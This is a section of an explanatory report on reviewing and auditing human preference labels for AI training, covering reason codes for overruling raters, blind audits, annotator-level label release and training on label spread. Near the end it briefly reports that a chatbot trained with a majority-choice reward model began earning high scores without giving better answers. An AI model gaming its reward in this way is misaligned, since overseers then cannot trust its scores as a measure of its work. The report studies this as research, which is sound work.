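An independent second look also produces false alarms. *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* covered 99,013 mammograms. The first reader recalled 2,928 women, of whom 616 (21%) had cancer. The second reader recalled another 612, of whom 82 (13%) had cancer. Doctors could use further tests to tell the cancers from the false alarms. No such test exists for matters of taste, so the procedure treats the reviewer's choice as another opinion until she can give a reason for preferring it.

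People in labeling projects show a similar pull toward whatever is on the screen. In *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations* (2016), people who corrected a computer's analysis of a sentence's grammar produced worse results than people who started from scratch. In a 1993 experiment discussed in that paper, people agreed with each other more when they corrected a computer's output, so higher agreement may not mean better labels.

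*Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) reports that people who check a proposed label for an object in an image accept it too readily. Removing the proposed label from the task reduced this bias, but the researchers estimated that doing so roughly doubled the burden and called it very costly at scale. They used a statistical correction instead, but without adjustment it would have turned even unanimous agreement into a probability of only about 0.6.

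To limit the cost, a vendor can hide the first label on a random fifth of each reviewer's queue and compare how often she disagrees there with how often she disagrees on the rest. It can also record her judgment twice, before and after she sees the label. *RITE* (2026), a test of AI shopping agents, used this second method to have people check automatic labels. Each person entered their own labels, which the software locked before showing the automatic ones and their rationales. The person then said whether they agreed. The researchers relied mainly on the locked labels, since the rationales might have swayed people.

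### Reasons for overruling a rater

A short list of reason codes makes the reviewer say what kind of disagreement she has found. The examples come from cases described earlier.

| Code | Example | What happens to the label | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual error | The rater prefers an answer that recommends the wrong mathematical method | The reviewer corrects the final label and cites the evidence | The rater gets an explanation, and the error counts in the rater's score |
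| Breach of a clear guideline | The rater prefers an English answer to a Korean request | The reviewer corrects the final label and cites the rule | The same |
| Ambiguous guideline | The guidelines don't rank concision and completeness | The final label waits for a ruling from the lab | The vendor dates the ruling, applies it to earlier items as well, and doesn't penalize the rater |
| Difference of judgment | Two nonsense poems appeal to different people | The rater's label stands, and the reviewer's goes beside it | The vendor may ask more raters, and nobody loses points |

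*From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank, 2025) makes much the same distinction between errors and legitimate differences, but acknowledges that they are still difficult to tell apart in practice.

Software can catch some slips without anyone having to judge the rater's taste. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) treats a record as an error if the rater prefers an answer but grades it "normal" and the rejected answer "good". It treats a difference as legitimate if two raters prefer the same answer and disagree only about whether the other one is "normal" or "bad". A vendor could return contradictory records to the rater before locking them, without involving a reviewer.

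Raters and reviewers also need a way to record that they have no real preference, as in some of the cases from *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*. Without that option, if two people chose arbitrarily and picked different answers, their disagreement would be recorded as a "difference of judgment".

The codes are easy to misuse. A reviewer who likes long answers can call every short one a breach of the rule to be helpful, especially if the vendor rewards her for finding errors. A reviewer short of time can choose "difference of judgment" to avoid looking up evidence. A vendor might discourage "ambiguous guideline" because it creates work for the customer. Honest people will also use the codes differently. The three researchers who sorted disputed pairs for Zhang and colleagues agreed only moderately on the causes, even though they had no stake in any rater's score.

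The two error codes are harder to abuse if reviewers must quote a rule or give a checkable source when they use them. A second person can also code a sample of changes without seeing the original codes. Comparing reviewers helps too. If two reviewers each overrule 100 randomly assigned labels, and one calls 60 of them breaches while the other calls 30, chance is unlikely to explain the difference, because it typically produces a gap of about seven.

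### A blind audit of overruled labels

The vendor or the lab can test whether reviewers are improving the labels by sending overruled items to raters who don't know about the changes. For example, an auditor could pick 400 overruled items at random and send each to five new raters. These raters would see the request and the two answers in random order, without any earlier labels or reasons. They should not have trained under the same team lead, because they may repeat the lead's reading. If each rater has to choose one answer, the five will always produce a majority.

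If the majority sides with the reviewer on 60% of the items, the 95% interval is

0.60 ± 1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 400) = 0.60 ± 0.048

or about 55% to 65%. This treats the 400 items as independent, but many share a reviewer. With ten reviewers, 40 items each and a correlation of ρ = 0.05, the design effect is 1 + 39 × 0.05 = 2.95, which widens the interval to about 52% to 68%. The audit can't rank individual reviewers, because a result based on 40 items has a margin of about 15 points.

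The audit requires 2,000 judgments, a tenth of the number the assumed project already pays for. Wages come to $2,500, assuming five minutes per judgment and $15 an hour.

For factual items, the 60% is an imperfect estimate of how often the reviewer was right. If fresh raters are right 80% of the time and make independent mistakes, a majority of five is right 94% of the time. The reviewer would then have been right on about 61% of the items, correcting about 245 labels and spoiling about 155. But reviewers probably overrule raters more often on hard questions. If fresh raters are right only 60% of the time on the items she overruled, their majority is right 68% of the time, and the same result implies that the reviewer was right on 77%. If most people share a misconception, the audit would count her corrections of it as mistakes. It is therefore better to check factual items with an expert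 or a reliable source than with five more raters.

On matters of taste, the same 60% is much weaker evidence for the reviewer. The audit would produce it, on average, if about 55% of people shared her preference on every pair. The other 45% would agree with the raters she overruled, so neither label alone would describe the pair well. The vendor can detect this by looking at the individual votes. With a 55–45 split, the five raters would be unanimous on only about 7% of pairs, whereas they would be unanimous on most questions with an obvious right answer. When the votes are close, the vendor should restore the first labels and deliver the vote split with them.

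The audit is therefore better reported separately for each reason code. With 100 items per code, a result near 60% has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, before allowing for corrections that share a reviewer. A sample that size could show, for example, that fresh raters support most corrections labeled "factual error" but only half of those labeled "breach of a clear guideline", which would suggest that reviewers are presenting their own preferences as rules. An audit of corrections alone misses mistakes that reviewers approved, so the auditor should also include some approved items.

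### Delivering individual labels

*On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets* (Prabhakaran, Mostafazadeh Davani and Díaz, 2021) describes four levels of detail at which dataset makers release labels. For the landlord's pair, the least detailed release would give only the label "A". The next would give the share of raters who chose A, two-thirds, which shows that the pair is contested. The third would give each rater's choice with an anonymous code for the rater, which would also let the lab check whether the person who chose B always prefers the longer answer. The fullest would add information about the raters' backgrounds.

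Prabhakaran and colleagues measured how closely each rater agreed with the majority label in data on hate speech, sentiment and emotion. When 82 people labeled whether texts expressed disgust, 27 of them agreed poorly with the majority label (kappa below 0.3). On sentiment, more than 450 of 1,481 people did. Agreement with the majority averaged 0.42 for White raters and 0.37 for Black raters, a statistically significant difference. Differences by gender and politics were not significant. The researchers acknowledge that some of the low scores may come from careless work. They recommend releasing individual labels, preferably anonymously, and letting users decide whether to combine them.

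Rater codes matter for later research. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) estimates how reliable each rater is from pairs that several people have judged. According to the paper, MultiPref identifies raters by code and HelpSteer2 doesn't, so of the two, only MultiPref lets researchers follow a rater from one pair to the next. Like the agreement filters described earlier, reliability scores can penalize a consistent minority opinion.

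Individual labels can also be used to predict what a particular person would choose. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (2025), a research competition, asked teams to predict both the spread of labels on an item and each person's own label. In *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025*, Ignatev, Li and colleagues (2025) report that a language model shown examples of a person's labels could effectively predict that person's other labels, and that combining these predictions gave a competitive estimate of the spread.

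### Training on the spread of labels

Preserving disagreement is more useful to a lab if training can use it. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested several ways of handling it. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate 1,761 chatbot answers on gender-related topics. About three people rated each answer on five-point scales. They then trained seven models on the toxicity ratings and had GPT-4o-mini score how toxic the models' new answers were.

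| Ratings used for training | Reduction in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Every rating | 0.242 |
| The average rating for each answer | 0.229 |
| The majority's rating | 0.158 |
| The first rater's rating | 0.146 |
| Only ratings on which everyone agreed | 0.039 |

Keeping only the answers on which all raters agreed may have worked poorly in large part because it left too little data. Raters disagreed on about 85% of the answers, so this method would keep only around 260 of the 1,761. But the amount of data can't explain everything, because averaging worked much better than taking the first rater's score, and both leave one rating per answer. Averaging may work because a single high toxicity rating still raises the average, whereas a majority vote would discard it. The raters scored answers one at a time, so the result may not carry over to choices between two answers.

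Results for comparison labels are mixed. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* trained small reward models either on the share of raters who preferred each answer or on the majority's choice. On RewardBench, the models trained on shares did worse with MultiPref data (71.7% against 75.9%) and better with HelpSteer3 data (79.4% against 77.7%). On a second test, PPE-P, they did slightly better with both datasets. The majority-trained models' probabilities tended to be less accurate. The researchers also used the MultiPref reward models to train chatbots, and the chatbot trained with the majority-choice model soon began earning high scores without giving better answers.

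The same paper points out a limit to what choices can reveal. Take a bell-curve model like the one described earlier, with a mean score μ and a standard deviation σ for each answer. Then

P(A preferred) = Φ( (μ_A − μ_B) ÷ √(σ_A² + σ_B²) )

where Φ gives the area under a standard bell curve to the left of a value. Doubling every μ and σ leaves the probability unchanged, so choices alone can't separate a small difference in quality with little disagreement from a large difference with a lot of it. The researchers solve this by adding two coarse labels for each answer, which state whether its quality is above a low threshold and a high one. The best versions of their model reached 82.1% on RewardBench with MultiPref and 83.8% with HelpSteer3. They took the coarse labels from other AI models, which may have passed on some of their own skill. A vendor could collect similar labels by asking raters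 to mark each answer as good, average or bad.

Separate ratings also let people accept more than one answer. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) had 20 Malaysians judge whether each of three answers to a question was acceptable and briefly explain why. On 85 of 107 questions (79%), at least two answers each had the approval of two out of three people, and choosing a single winner would discard all but one. The researchers interpret this as a sign of several valid cultural perspectives. But participants accepted 65% of all answers, and accepting that share at random would produce the same pattern on about 80% of questions. The written explanations are therefore better evidence of distinct perspectives than the 79%. The study didn't train a reward model.

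### Cost, privacy, confidentiality and a single policy

Extra labels and written reasons cost money, as both Xu and colleagues and Wan, Wang and colleagues (2025) concede. In *From Noise to Nuance*, Wan, Wang and colleagues recommend paying raters to explain their choices and share relevant experiences and values. They didn't test this approach, but they illustrate it with an imagined case in which a social worker, a lawyer and a journalist judge which of two answers about card skimming is more harmful. They describe their recommendations as a toolbox, and a lab that only needs basic labels can skip most of them. In the assumed project, extra first labels on a tenth of the pairs and the 400-item audit would together add 4,000 judgments, or 20%.

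Rater codes protect privacy only partly. If four people label a rare language, a colleague could probably identify them, and a written explanation can reveal someone's religion or politics. Wan and colleagues recommend informed consent and anonymizing such material where possible. The vendor can keep the list that links codes to names, and deliver reason codes without the accompanying text. It should also agree with the lab not to remove people merely for dissenting. Otherwise, raters will have a new reason to conform, because their dissent is on record.

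Confidentiality is a stronger argument against publishing labels than against delivering them to the lab. The lab already has the requests and answers, so giving it the first labels exposes none of its secrets to outsiders. Those labels would show the lab how often the vendor's reviewers overrule raters, which the vendor may prefer to hide, so a lab that wants them should require them in the contract. Individual ratings can also be published, as HelpSteer2's later were.

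A lab can keep a record of disagreement even if its chatbot has to follow one policy, whatever raters think. Xu and colleagues compare this to courts, which issue one binding ruling and still record the dissenting opinions. A lab that wants prescriptive labels can likewise train on the final label and keep the first labels to find out where its policy is unclear or unpopular.

A record of disagreement can also help a lab defend a consistent policy. Zhang and colleagues used a model trained on the spread of labels to find the 50 most divisive requests in WildBench, a test in which an AI judge scores chatbots. On 21 of them, some chatbots complied and others refused, and the judge preferred the chatbot that complied in all 21 cases. A lab that had deliberately taught its chatbot to refuse such requests would lose points for following its own policy, and it would need to know which requests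 were contested to see why.
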